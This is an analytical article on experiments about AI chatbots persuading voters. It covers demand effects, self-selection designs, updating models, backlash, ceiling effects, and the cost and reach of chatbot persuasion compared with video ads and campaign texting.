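Mummolo and Peterson tested for demand effects by trying to cause them. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people, recruited through a survey company or Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In one experiment, participants read a news article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some versions stressed the group's right to free speech.

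Before their experiments began, Mummolo and Peterson gave randomly chosen participants information about the purpose, ranging from a hint to the hypothesis itself. If people like to please researchers, those who knew the hypothesis should have shown larger effects, but on average they did not. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants money for answering as the researchers expected. Even this offer changed the results in only some experiments, and it made no detectable difference when they pooled all the experiments.

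The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses an objection from the researcher Gaurav Sood, that these results may show no demand effects simply because participants don't read carefully enough to notice what the researcher wants. If so, the finding is less reassuring about chat experiments, because participants have to read enough to write a reply.

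Mummolo and Peterson also give reasons why online surveys should resist demand effects, but these apply poorly to chat experiments. One reason is that participants see only one version of the material, so they can't easily work out what the researchers are comparing. In a persuasion chat, participants answer the same questions before and after a one-sided argument, which makes the purpose fairly easy to guess. Another reason is that an automated survey has no experimenter to give cues, whereas a chatbot that argues for one side gives them constantly.

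Participants who guess a study's purpose do not necessarily give the answers they think researchers want, though. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, all participants knew that the researchers might ask them to follow political creators online. When asked what they thought the study was for, 73 per cent included the effect of creators on political attitudes among their answers. The researchers then used official turnout records to identify the 28 per cent of participants who said they had voted but had not. These people seemed the most likely to give other flattering answers, but the effects on their political positions were nearly the same as on everyone else's. The check is imperfect, because wanting to look like a good citizen is different from wanting to help a researcher.

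The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give a rough upper limit on compliance. Participants in all the persuasion groups answered questions about the same positions, after a conversation whose purpose was equally plain. If politeness added a fixed number of points, it should have added the same number in every group. Conversations with randomly chosen laypeople had a total effect of 4.7 points. Unless the laypeople's arguments moved people away from the position, politeness can hardly account for more than that, and at least nine of the AI's 13.9 points would need another explanation.

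This reasoning fails if people comply more with a persuader who argues harder. Someone who has just read 37 factual claims may feel ruder disagreeing than someone who has read a few. But compliance would not explain the part of the effect that lasted for months. It may well add a few points to the immediate result, but is unlikely to explain most of that result.

### Letting some participants choose

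Selection remains the hardest of these problems, but political scientists have found a way round it by forcing some participants and letting others choose. Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self-Selection*, showed how to recover the effect on each kind of person. Applied to a chatbot, their design would work like this:

1. Software randomly assigns each participant to a forced group, a control group or a choice group.
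2. The forced group talks to the persuasive chatbot and the control group does something neutral. People in the choice group pick whichever of the two they prefer.
3. The researchers record the share of the choice group that picks the chatbot. Call this share $\alpha$, the people who pick it choosers, and the rest avoiders.
4. Everyone rates the issue, and the researchers calculate the average for each group, written $\bar{Y}$.

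Random assignment means that all three groups contain about the same share of choosers, even though nobody can identify them in the forced and control groups. The choice group differs from the control group in only one respect, which is that its choosers heard the argument. Any gap between those two averages must therefore come from the choosers, and dividing it by their share gives the effect on each of them. In the same way, the forced group differs from the choice group only because its avoiders heard the argument:

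$$\tau_{\text{choosers}}=\frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{choice}}-\bar{Y}_{\text{control}}}{\alpha}\qquad \tau_{\text{avoiders}}=\frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{forced}}-\bar{Y}_{\text{choice}}}{1-\alpha}$$

In an invented example, the control group averages 44 points, the forced group averages 50, and 20 per cent of the choice group pick the chatbot. An ordinary experiment would stop at the six-point difference between forced and control. The choice group's average determines what lies behind it:

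| Choice group's average | Effect on choosers | Effect on avoiders |
|---|---|---|
| 44.4 | 2 points | 7 points |
| 45.8 | 9 points | 5.25 points |

If the average is 44.4, the six-point result is three times the chatbot's effect on its real audience. If the average is 45.8, the result is too low by a third. Comparing the forced and control groups can't show which case is true, however carefully the experiment is run.

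The design gives less precise estimates when fewer people choose the chatbot. Suppose each group has 2,500 people and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If 20 per cent of people chose the chatbot, the effect on them is that difference divided by 0.2, and its standard error is about 3.5 points, which is already large. If only 1 per cent chose it, the standard error would be about 71 points and the estimate would be worthless. Adjusting for each person's starting attitude would help, but not nearly enough.

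The method also assumes that an argument affects people equally whether they chose it or were assigned it, but someone who resents being assigned it may argue back more. And it requires the study's options to resemble those in everyday life, where the alternative to a political chatbot is rarely another survey task.

*Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (Arceneaux and Johnson, 2013) reports experiments on American partisan news programmes. Forced viewing made people's attitudes more polarised, but the overall effect shrank when viewers could switch to entertainment. In experiments that asked people beforehand what they liked to watch, forced exposure had more effect on those who preferred entertainment, and would normally have been watching something else, than on those who preferred news.

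De Benedictis-Kessner, Baum, Berinsky and Yamamoto (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, reached a less clear-cut conclusion. They offered a choice among right-leaning Fox News, left-leaning MSNBC and entertainment. With three options, the subtraction above no longer works, because a person who avoids Fox might pick either of the others. So they asked all participants which option they preferred, then randomly assigned them either to choose freely or to receive one of the options. They used the free-choice group to measure how well stated preferences matched real choices, and their analysis accounted for the mismatch.

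They found that partisan media could polarise both regular consumers and people who would not normally consume it. Exposure to the opposing side's media could also bring the two audiences closer together. The two studies provide no single factor for adjusting forced-exposure results. People who avoid partisan media may be easier to persuade than those who choose it, as Arceneaux and Johnson found, but regular consumers can also be persuaded.

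The AI experiments by Hackenburg, Chen, Lin and their colleagues had no group that could choose whether to talk to the chatbot, so we don't know which row of the invented table is closer to the truth for chatbots. The finding that people who trust AI change their views more suggests the second row, if they are also the people who would choose to talk to a chatbot. The first row is more likely if those who choose to talk mostly support the chatbot's side already and have little room to move.

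### Knowing that it is a machine

Participants in the 2026 experiments didn't know that they were talking to a machine, so they may have been easier to persuade than a public that knows.

In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues tested this by having the same chatbot introduce itself to some participants as an AI and to others as a human. The difference in persuasive effect was 0.00 points on the five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033. After five weeks it was 0.018 points, also well within the range of chance. The immediate result is precise enough to rule out a difference of more than about 0.065 points, or a little under a fifth of the chatbot's total effect. Lin and colleagues' participants also shifted their views, even though they knew throughout that they were talking to an AI.

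These results measure how a label affects people who are already in the conversation. Few paid participants will leave because of a label, since leaving early may cost them their fee. If a disclosure halved the number of people who replied to a campaign's chatbot, the chatbot's effect on the population would be much smaller, but these figures would not change. The word "AI" also doesn't identify who is behind the system, and people might respond differently to "This is an AI run by the other party."

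### Assistants people already trust

Captive samples may understate the influence of a chatbot that people already use and trust. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the persuaders and participants in the 2026 experiments were strangers, and that messages from people one knows can be unusually effective. They suggest that a friend or a doctor might therefore do better against the AI than their debaters did. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that someone has consulted every day for a year.

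A chatbot in an experiment has no history with the participant. An assistant that someone already uses may have fixed their spreadsheet and explained a blood test, and they may come to trust its answers about politics as well. Users also raise the subject themselves, when they want an answer, and unlike participants they have not just committed to a rating of their own opinion.

There is little direct evidence for this. Trust in AI correlates with larger effects, but people who trust AI may be easier for anyone to persuade. The questions about regular chatbot use in Canada and Poland don't settle it either, because even heavy users were using the experiment's chatbot for the first time. A proper test would have to vary the political slant of assistants that people already rely on, which raises ethical problems.

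Trust could also limit an assistant's influence. Someone who has relied on it for a year has had time to learn how it usually answers, and may notice when its answers start to promote a view. A participant who talks to a chatbot once for 14 minutes has no earlier answers to compare.

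## How prior attitudes change the size of the effect

In the invented campaign, the chatbot moved aligned people by 2 points, opposed people by 6 and indifferent people by 8. A simple model of how people weigh new information against their existing beliefs produces the same ordering and helps explain why the same chatbot can have very different effects in different elections.

### A model of updating

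Suppose a person's prior attitude consists of a position on the 0–100 scale and a standard deviation that measures how unsure they are of it. A message also has a position, which is the answer it argues for, and a standard deviation, which measures how unreliable the reader thinks it is. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the best way to combine the two positions is to average them, weighting each by one divided by its variance (the standard deviation squared). After some rearranging, this gives:

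$$\text{shift}=k\times(\text{message position}-\text{prior position})\qquad k=\frac{\text{prior variance}}{\text{prior variance}+\text{message variance}}$$

A person's attitude moves a fraction $k$ of the way from where it started to the message's position. This fraction is close to 1 for someone who is very unsure and trusts the source, and close to 0 for someone who is very sure or has very little trust in the source.

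The table applies the formula to a message that argues for a position of 80. All the numbers are invented. Readers assign the message a standard deviation of 30 in the fourth column and 60 in the last column, where they distrust its source.

| Reader | Prior position | Prior standard deviation | Shift, points | Shift if the reader distrusts the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm opponent | 20 | 10 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
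| Undecided | 50 | 20 | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| Firm supporter | 75 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

For the firm opponent, the prior variance is 100 and the message variance is 900, so $k$ is 100/1,000, or a tenth. The opponent starts at 20 and the message is at 80, so the opponent moves a tenth of 60 points, or 6 points. The firm supporter is just as sure and also moves a tenth of the way, but starts only 5 points from the message and so moves half a point. The undecided person starts half as far from the message as the opponent but moves about three times the fraction of the way, or about 9 points.

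The order of the first two rows is sensitive to the assumed standard deviations. An opponent with a standard deviation of about 13 instead of 10 would move as far as the undecided person. So we can't tell from the model whether opposed or indifferent people are generally easier to persuade. That depends on how firmly the opponents hold their views, which persuasion studies seldom measure.

Distrust shrinks every shift in the table by at least two-thirds. In politics, the distrust probably comes mostly from opponents, because people tend to distrust the other side's sources. If only the opponent distrusts the source, the shifts are 1.6, 9.2 and 0.5, and the opponent looks almost immovable.

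The model has two weaknesses. It can match almost any set of shifts towards a message if someone picks the standard deviations after seeing the results, so it is only useful for predictions made in advance. It also never predicts movement away from a message, because $k$ can't be negative. But someone who thinks a source always argues against their interests might reasonably take its endorsement of a policy as a reason to oppose it.

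### Three elections and a ballot measure

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) provides a good test because its experiments used much the same method in races that voters knew to different degrees. The US presidential experiment ran in late August and early September 2024. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump), exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI randomly assigned to support one of the candidates, and then rated their preference again. The researchers gave the AI each participant's starting preference and instructed it to win support for its candidate, encourage that candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting.

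Experiments before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections followed the same format. A fourth experiment, in Massachusetts, was about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. When participants had strong opinions, the AI always argued against their view, and the researchers compared them with a control group. Participants in the middle talked to an AI that argued either for or against the measure.

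| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Difference, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | pro-Trump AI and pro-Harris AI | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canada | 1,530 | pro-Poilievre AI and pro-Carney AI | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Poland | 2,118 | pro-Nawrocki AI and pro-Trzaskowski AI | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Massachusetts, strong opponents | 99 | AI arguing for the measure and control | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
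| Massachusetts, people in the middle | 193 | AI arguing for and AI arguing against | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Massachusetts, strong supporters | 209 | AI arguing against the measure and control | 5.6 (2.3 to 8.9) |

The figures for Canada and Poland are for the AI's standard instructions. Some participants in those countries talked to versions with other instructions.

News reports mostly gave a different measure, the change in opponents' ratings from before to after the conversation. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris AI moved about 3.9 points towards her, while Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump AI moved about 1.5 points towards him. Vanguard reports that opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points.

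Before-and-after changes can mislead when people start at the end of the scale. Someone who first answers 100 can only drift down, which looks like persuasion, and these three experiments had no neutral conversation to measure that drift. But the comparison between the two AIs is randomised, and it gives nearly the same result. Lin and colleagues' regressions estimate that the groups assigned to the two AIs ended about 3.7 points apart among people who initially leaned well towards Trump, and about 2.1 points apart among those who leaned well towards Harris. If each AI barely moves people already on its side, these gaps come mostly from its effect on opponents.

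The results fit some of the model's predictions. On average, opponents moved towards the message in every experiment, and people who trusted AI more moved further. The Massachusetts results don't settle whether the undecided move more than opponents. If the two AIs influenced people in the middle equally, each moved them by about 11 points, which is well within the interval for strong opponents.

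The experiments probably also reduced distrust of the source. According to the journal's press summary, carried by Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But the researchers had introduced it as neutral, and participants who believed that would treat its messages as more precise evidence (with a lower standard deviation) than a campaign's.

### Arguments people have already heard

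The difference between the two AIs was more than three times as large in Canada and Poland as in the United States. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (the paper's title during review), the researchers suggest a potential explanation, which they leave for others to test. Americans may have already heard a lot about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so further facts had less effect.

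A person who has already heard an argument may not react when an experimenter presents it, because it has already had its effect. Political scientists call this pretreatment. James Druckman and Thomas Leeper argued in 2012 that experiments on political communication neglect what participants heard beforehand.

In the updating model, suppose the undecided person in the table reads three messages, each arguing for 80, equally reliable and based on separate evidence. The first moves them 9.2 points, from 50 to 59.2. They are now closer to 80 and surer of their view, with a standard deviation of about 16.6 instead of 20, so the second message moves them only 4.9 points and the third 3.0. A researcher who recruits this person after the second message will measure only the third message's effect of 3 points, although the three messages together moved them 17. If the messages repeat the same evidence,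 the later shifts should be smaller still.

A small effect on a pretreated audience, one that has already heard similar arguments, may mean that the arguments are weak or that they had most of their effect before the experiment. The difference hardly matters to a forecaster who wants to know what one more chatbot would add to a crowded campaign, since the small effect is the right estimate either way. It matters a lot to someone who wants to apply the American result to a little-known race.

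The Massachusetts experiment supports the pretreatment explanation. It ran in the week before the same US election, and the AI still produced large shifts on a question that had received far less attention than the presidency. So Americans in general were not too set in their views to be persuaded. Each of the two foreign races also had a main candidate who was new to electoral politics. Mark Carney had become Liberal leader only weeks before the Canadian vote, and Karol Nawrocki, a historian who ran a state institute, had never held elected office.

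But the contests also differed in other ways. A ballot measure on psychedelics has no party label, while voters may stick with a presidential candidate out of party loyalty, however much they know about the candidate. One of the paper's referees asked whether polarisation, or having two main parties instead of several, might explain the gap. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomise the pretreatment, for example by showing the arguments to randomly chosen participants weeks before everyone talks to the same chatbot.

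Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue beforehand and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This adds a little evidence that new information changes people's attitudes less when they already know more about the issue. However, the figures measure the AI's lead over humans, not its total effect, and people who know more about an issue differ from others in many ways.

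### Whether opponents dig in

Much of the older literature would have predicted that opponents would barely change their minds. According to theories of politically motivated reasoning, people discount unwelcome facts because they judge evidence by whether it suits their side. Some versions also predict backlash, in which an unwelcome argument leaves people more firmly opposed than if they had never heard it.

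In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students who felt strongly about the death penalty two studies to read, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it did not. Both sides rated the study they liked as more convincing and reported that their views had become more extreme. In 2006, Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found similar polarisation over gun control and affirmative action, mostly among people with strong views or good political knowledge. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that a correction about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction made conservatives more likely to believe that Iraq had them.

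Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock tested for backlash in three large survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They compared people who received evidence against their view with similar people who received none, to see whether the first group ended up holding that view more strongly. They found no sign of this, even in conditions that should favour it in theory. The 1979 death penalty study had asked students how their views had changed, which is a weaker test because people are poor judges of that. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter also tried to provoke backlash with factual corrections on 52 issues and failed.

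In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock finds across many survey experiments that information moves people on opposite sides of an issue in the same direction and by similar amounts. Their opinions therefore stay about as far apart as they were before.

Coppock's result seems to conflict with the updating model, in which the firm opponent moves twelve times as far as the firm supporter, but a version of the model that uses probabilities comes closer to it. Suppose an argument doubles the odds people give to a claim being true. Someone who starts at 20 per cent goes to 33, someone at 50 goes to 67, and someone at 80 goes to 89. These shifts of about 13, 17 and 9 points are all in the same direction and much closer in size. The first version suits messages that argue for a particular position, such as a tax rate of 30 per cent, while the second is better for evidence that a claim is true.

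The chatbot results clearly support Coppock's claim about direction. Lin and colleagues go further and argue that their results contradict theories of motivated reasoning, because opponents moved the most and facts accounted for much of the effect. When they told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the difference between the two AIs fell from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. David Rand, a senior author, told AFP in a report carried by Vanguard that such findings go against the dominant narrative in political psychology.

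This is persuasive evidence against backlash and against the idea that partisans ignore unwelcome facts. It is less persuasive against milder motivated reasoning, in which people give unwelcome evidence less weight than it deserves. In the table, an opponent who unfairly treats a message as twice as unreliable as it is still moves 1.6 points towards it. The bias removes nearly three-quarters of the effect, but an experiment would show a positive shift and no backlash. To detect the bias, researchers would need to know how far a fair-minded person with the same prior attitude and trust in the source would have moved. Honest distrust of a source and a wish to avoid its conclusion can produce the same response, and Druckman and Mary McGrath made a similar point about climate opinion in 2019.

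A referee pointed out in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* that the instructions for the no-facts comparison also banned counterevidence, rationality and critical thinking. Some of the lost persuasion could therefore come from the AI arguing badly in general rather than from the lack of facts.

Backlash may be more common outside short survey experiments. In a 2018 study, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to spend a month following a bot that shared messages from politicians and commentators on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became more conservative, while Democrats who followed the conservative bot showed no clear change. A month of such messages may feel more like an attack than a polite conversation about healthcare does. This is a single result from one platform, but the study's setting is closer to open deployment than those of most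 experiments that find no backlash.

Most of these experiments also rule out the simplest form of resistance, which is to stop listening.

### Room to move

Supporters often seem harder to persuade than opponents simply because they have less room to move up the scale. On a 100-point scale, a person who starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points, however convincing the argument. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. In the study by Lin and colleagues, most people who already favoured the AI's candidate started at or very near the end of the scale.

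Their results on turnout show how a ceiling on the scale can hide an effect. They asked participants how likely they were to vote, from 0 to 100, and at least half of Trump's supporters answered 100 before the conversation. Among those who didn't, stated likelihood of voting was 4.0 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump AI than after talking to the pro-Harris AI. Among those already at 100, the difference was 0.8 points. For Harris supporters, the corresponding differences in favour of the pro-Harris AI were 5.2 and 0.5 points. An average over all supporters would greatly understate how much the AI could motivate people who still had some doubt about voting.

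The turnout results also show that people who already support the persuader's candidate can respond to persuasion even when their preference can't get any stronger. The AIs had some success encouraging their own side to vote, but no detectable success discouraging the other side. A campaign that measured only candidate preference would miss the effect on turnout.

Ceiling effects also complicate two figures from Hackenburg and colleagues. They report that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points for participants at the 25th percentile of prior agreement with the assigned position and 3.7 points for those at the 75th. The AI's total effect on each group is this lead plus the human persuaders' effect. If humans moved the less favourable group by 9 points, for example, the AI moved it by 17.7.

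Differences in effect size between people with different prior attitudes may be weak evidence of who is easier to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who already agreed had less room to change. Suppose that people who did not already agree started at 30 on a 100-point scale and those who did started at 70 (both figures are invented). The first group would have 70 points of room and the second 30, and AI's lead would be about 12 per cent of the available room in both. The two groups could therefore be equally persuadable.

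Dividing a shift by the available room gives an estimate of $k$ when a message argues for the very end of the scale, because the room is then the distance to the message. If two groups have the same $k$, they differ only in how far they disagree with the persuader, whereas a difference in $k$ means they differ in how sure they are of their views or how much they trust the source.

A cleaner way to find real differences in persuadability is to argue only against what people already think, as the Massachusetts experiment did. Strong opponents and strong supporters of the ballot measure to legalise psychedelics both had room to move across most of the scale, so a ceiling effect can't explain why opponents moved 14.8 points and supporters only 5.6. Perhaps supporters had heard the case against drugs many times, while opponents had rarely heard the case for them. But with only 99 strong opponents,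 chance could just barely produce a difference this large. The arguments for the measure may also have been better than the arguments against it.

### Captive opponents

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 per cent of participants who initially opposed the position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on which group the human came from.

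These percentages depend heavily on where the opponents started. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 50 and all moved up by 14 points, only the 28 per cent who began above 36 would cross the midpoint. If they were spread evenly between 30 and 50, the same shift would convert 70 per cent. Some people just below the midpoint would also have crossed it after a neutral chat, so the AI did not cause all of the 48 per cent. The comparison with human persuaders is more reliable, because random assignment gave the AI and the humans a similar mix of opponents. The AI's conversion rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than the humans' rate.

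So opponents who take part in a conversation quite often change their minds. But researchers recruited these opponents for the experiments, so the results measure $\tau$ in the population formula for opposed people. They don't measure $x$, the share who would receive the message.

In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues describe getting opposition supporters to engage as a major challenge for anyone who wants to use a persuasive chatbot in a campaign. Opponents' distrust reduces how much they change their views, and it also gives them a reason not to start the conversation. An operator may be able to hide who is behind the chatbot, but then has to give people some other reason to talk to it. Broadcasters have more ways to reach a hostile audience, though some propaganda has pushed opposed listeners further away.

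If 0.2 per cent of opponents talked to an AI, as in the invented campaign, and each of them moved by 14.8 points, as in Massachusetts, the average shift among all opponents would be only 0.03 points.

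## What it takes to get people to talk to a persuasive chatbot

The 0.2 per cent in that calculation is invented, but real engagement rates are also low. When researchers and campaigns have invited the public to talk to a political chatbot, about 0.4 to 2 per cent of invitations have led to a conversation. The cost of each conversation therefore includes contacting the dozens or hundreds of people who ignored the invitation.

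### Recruiting with advertisements

Chen and colleagues, who found a chatbot about as persuasive as a teacher's video or a campaign advertisement, also tried to get people to talk to one through advertising. In February 2025, they spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements, which reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks. Only 55 people, fewer than one in ten of those who clicked, wrote anything to the chatbot.

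The following month they offered $1 for having a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw this advertisement, 102 wrote to the chatbot at least once and 73, or 0.9 per cent, wrote at least twice. The payment seems to have helped, since the share who wrote at least once was about three times as high as before. But it also attracted people who only wanted the dollar. Of the 248 people who took part, 168 gave an email address to claim the payment, so at least 66 people claimed it without writing anything. In the median conversation, the only text was the chatbot's opening line, which introduced the topic and asked for the person's thoughts but made no argument.

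The third source was Prolific, the site where Chen and colleagues had recruited participants for their experiments. A conversation there costs about $2.39, including the participant's payment, Prolific's fee and the computing.

Chen and colleagues converted these prices into a cost per persuaded voter by assuming that a conversation raises a person's chance of supporting the policy by five percentage points, roughly the effect that remained after five weeks in their first experiment. On this assumption, it takes 20 conversations to gain one supporter.

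| Source of conversations | People reached | Conversations counted | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, unpaid | 14,523 | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | 8,253 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | about 110,000 US users available | – | $2.39 | $48 |

A "persuaded voter" here is one more person who would say in a survey that they support lower college fees for undocumented immigrants, and nobody observed how people voted.

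The two Meta figures also include people who wrote only one message, as if they had had the whole conversation. Participants in the first experiment typically wrote four messages and about 100 words. If we count only the 73 people who wrote at least twice, the cost per persuaded voter for the advertisement offering $1 rises from $53 to about $73.

### The comparison with video

For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated what it would cost to persuade people with unskippable YouTube ads. Campaign professionals told them that these ads cost about $50 per thousand showings during the 2024 election, or five cents each. The teacher's video had also left an effect of about five percentage points after five weeks, but participants had to watch it and were told to pay close attention, so the effect on ordinary YouTube viewers should be smaller.

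The field discount is a message's effect in real use divided by its effect in a survey experiment, for people who receive it in both, so a field discount of 14 per cent means that 14 per cent of the survey effect remains. Field experiments can measure the discount for some kinds of message, but Chen and colleagues had to rely on judgement. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would remain in a real YouTube campaign. The median answer was 14 per cent, and answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent.

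Chen and colleagues then used the lowest answer, 1 per cent, for the video. This reduces its effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, so a campaign would have to pay $100 for 2,000 showings to persuade one person. They assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect outside the survey (a field discount of 100 per cent), which put its cost at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter.

The discounts matter far more to this result than anything the researchers measured. The general formula is:

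$$\text{cost per persuaded voter}=\frac{\text{cost of exposing one person}}{\text{survey effect}\times\text{field discount}}$$

For the video, the cost of exposure is $0.05 and the survey effect is 0.05, so a persuaded voter costs $1 divided by the field discount. For the chatbot with the unpaid advertisement, exposure costs $3.68 and the survey effect is the same, so the cost is about $74 divided by the field discount. Applying the same discount to both gives:

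| Field discount for both | Video | Advertised chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $74 |
| 14% | $7 | $530 |
| 1% | $100 | $7,400 |

The published comparison is between the $100 in the bottom row and the $74 in the top row, but within any one row, the video is about 74 times cheaper.

The two discounts may differ. People can look away from an advertisement they can't skip, whereas someone who answers a chatbot has probably read at least part of what it wrote, which is a good reason to expect the chatbot to keep more of its survey effect. But if the video keeps 1 per cent of its survey effect, the advertised chatbot is cheaper only if it keeps more than about 74 per cent. If the video keeps 14 per cent, as the median expert expected, the chatbot would have to be about ten times as effective in real use as in the experiment to be cheaper.

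The figure for people recruited through Meta seems unlikely to be above 74 per cent. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that these people engaged less with the chatbot than Prolific participants did. The researchers acknowledge that this could make their estimate for the chatbot too favourable.

Some of their other choices also make the video look expensive. According to Google, these advertisements cost $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand showings. At those prices, the video would cost between $5 and $16 per persuaded voter, even with the 1 per cent discount. The experts were also asked to estimate the effect one day after viewing as a share of the immediate effect in the survey. Their answers therefore already allow for a day's fading, but Chen and colleagues applied the 1 per cent to an effect that had faded for five weeks.

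The comparison might favour the video because the five-point effect comes from a three-minute film, while most campaign advertisements last 30 or 60 seconds. But in the second experiment, a 43-second advertisement on the same issue raised support by 19 points immediately afterwards, compared with 16 for the film in the first experiment. The shorter length doesn't seem to have weakened the immediate effect much, although no one measured whether the advertisement's effect lasted.

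Chen and colleagues describe the calculation as a bounding exercise, so it is reasonable to use assumptions that favor the chatbot. It gives an idea of how cheap AI persuasion could be if everything went well. Readers are likely to take it as an estimate of which method is cheaper, but it is a poor one. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports the range from the version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, $48 to $75 against $100, but doesn't mention the two discounts.

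### How far recruitment can grow

The discounts also affect how the methods compare in scale. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million viewers, which Chen and colleagues estimate would persuade 21,000 voters. Chatbot conversations with every active American user of Prolific would persuade about 5,500. If 130 million people, about half of American adults, saw the Meta advertisement that offered $1, 1.1 million conversations would follow and 57,000 voters would be persuaded.

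On these figures, the chatbot appears able to persuade more people than the video, which is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues conclude about scale. This is again because they cut the video's effect by 99 per cent but did not cut the chatbot's. If both effects were cut by 14 per cent, the video would persuade about 294,000 people and the chatbot about 8,000, even though the chatbot's advertisement would reach three times as many people. The case for their conclusion that conventional advertising is easier to scale up is therefore stronger than it appears from their own numbers.

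Even the figure of 1.1 million conversations may be too high, because the advertisements came from a university, and people tend to respond better to universities than to other organisations that ask for their time. A political party would probably get fewer replies.

### Newer models

A more persuasive chatbot would need fewer conversations per persuaded voter. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, in August 2025, four models raised support for the lower college fees by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. Their effects ranged from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.

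The advance over the earlier paper, which found no difference between chatbot and video, looks less clear when the two sets of results are compared. The figures are percentage-point changes in support for the position argued.

| Issue | Chatbot, March 2025 | Video, March 2025 | Chatbots, August 2025 | Video, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College fees for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 | 19.1 | 20.3 | 13.5 |
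| Against a higher minimum wage | 12.5 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 5.9 |

On college fees, the newer chatbots were exactly as persuasive as the older model, and their lead over the video came from the video's weaker result. On the minimum wage, they were about one point more persuasive than the older model. The researchers calculated the 5.9 for the minimum wage video by reweighting the 9.7 from March to match the new participants, because a technical fault had replaced the video with a blank page.

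Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbots' lead to recent gains in the models' general capabilities. That could still be right if people became harder to persuade about immigration between March and August, because a chatbot would then have had to improve to keep its full effect. But the August participants may simply have responded less to video. Including the older model in the new experiment would have helped separate these explanations.

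The instructions had also changed. In 2025, the team told the chatbot to keep each reply under 60 words and gave it detailed advice on building rapport. The newer chatbots were told either simply to persuade or to argue using information, and they wrote about 614 words per conversation, more than twice as many as the older one. Telling them to use information didn't help overall. It slightly raised the effect of three models but lowered GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7 points, so the benefit found in the levers experiments may depend on the model.

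The newer chatbots' persuasive advantage over video offsets little of the cost of recruiting people to talk to them. On college fees, they were 1.5 times as persuasive as the video. If both effects shrank by the same proportion in the field, this would reduce the advertised chatbot's cost for the same amount of persuasion from 74 times the video's to about 49 times. On the minimum wage, where the chatbots' lead was larger, the chatbot would still cost about 32 times as much. To match the video's cost on college fees without a more persuasive chatbot, a campaign would have to cut the price of a conversation from $3.68 to about 7.5 cents.

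### Campaigns that text voters

Texting is a cheaper way to start conversations, and several firms sold AI texting to campaigns before the November 2026 US midterms. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a campaign supplies its speeches, press releases and policy positions, and the software sends each voter an opening text. If the voter replies, a language model continues the conversation using the campaign's material. One vendor's system scores each person from 0, for someone who despises the candidate, to 100, for someone ready to work for the campaign.

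Marty Santalucia, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political, told CBS News that the firm had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations (about 1.2 per cent of texts). The firm sells the product, and CBS News doesn't report what it counts as a conversation. The share of people who replied could be higher if the firm texted some of them more than once. The rate was similar in a single campaign by Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House of Representatives in West Virginia. He sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 recipients (1.7 per cent) had an exchange with the chatbot.

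Santalucia says that between 10 and 20 per cent of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. That would be 3,500 to 7,000 people, or roughly one or two for every thousand texts. A typical political chat in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted much less time, 14 minutes, but the hour may include long gaps because people often answer texts between other tasks.

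At a hypothetical price of two cents per text, a 1.2 per cent reply rate gives a cost of about $1.70 per conversation, less than half that of the unpaid Meta advertisement. If the chatbot's effect is again five percentage points, the cost per persuaded voter is around $35 divided by the field discount. That is still far more than the video costs at the same discount, but texting lets a campaign choose whom to contact by name and address.

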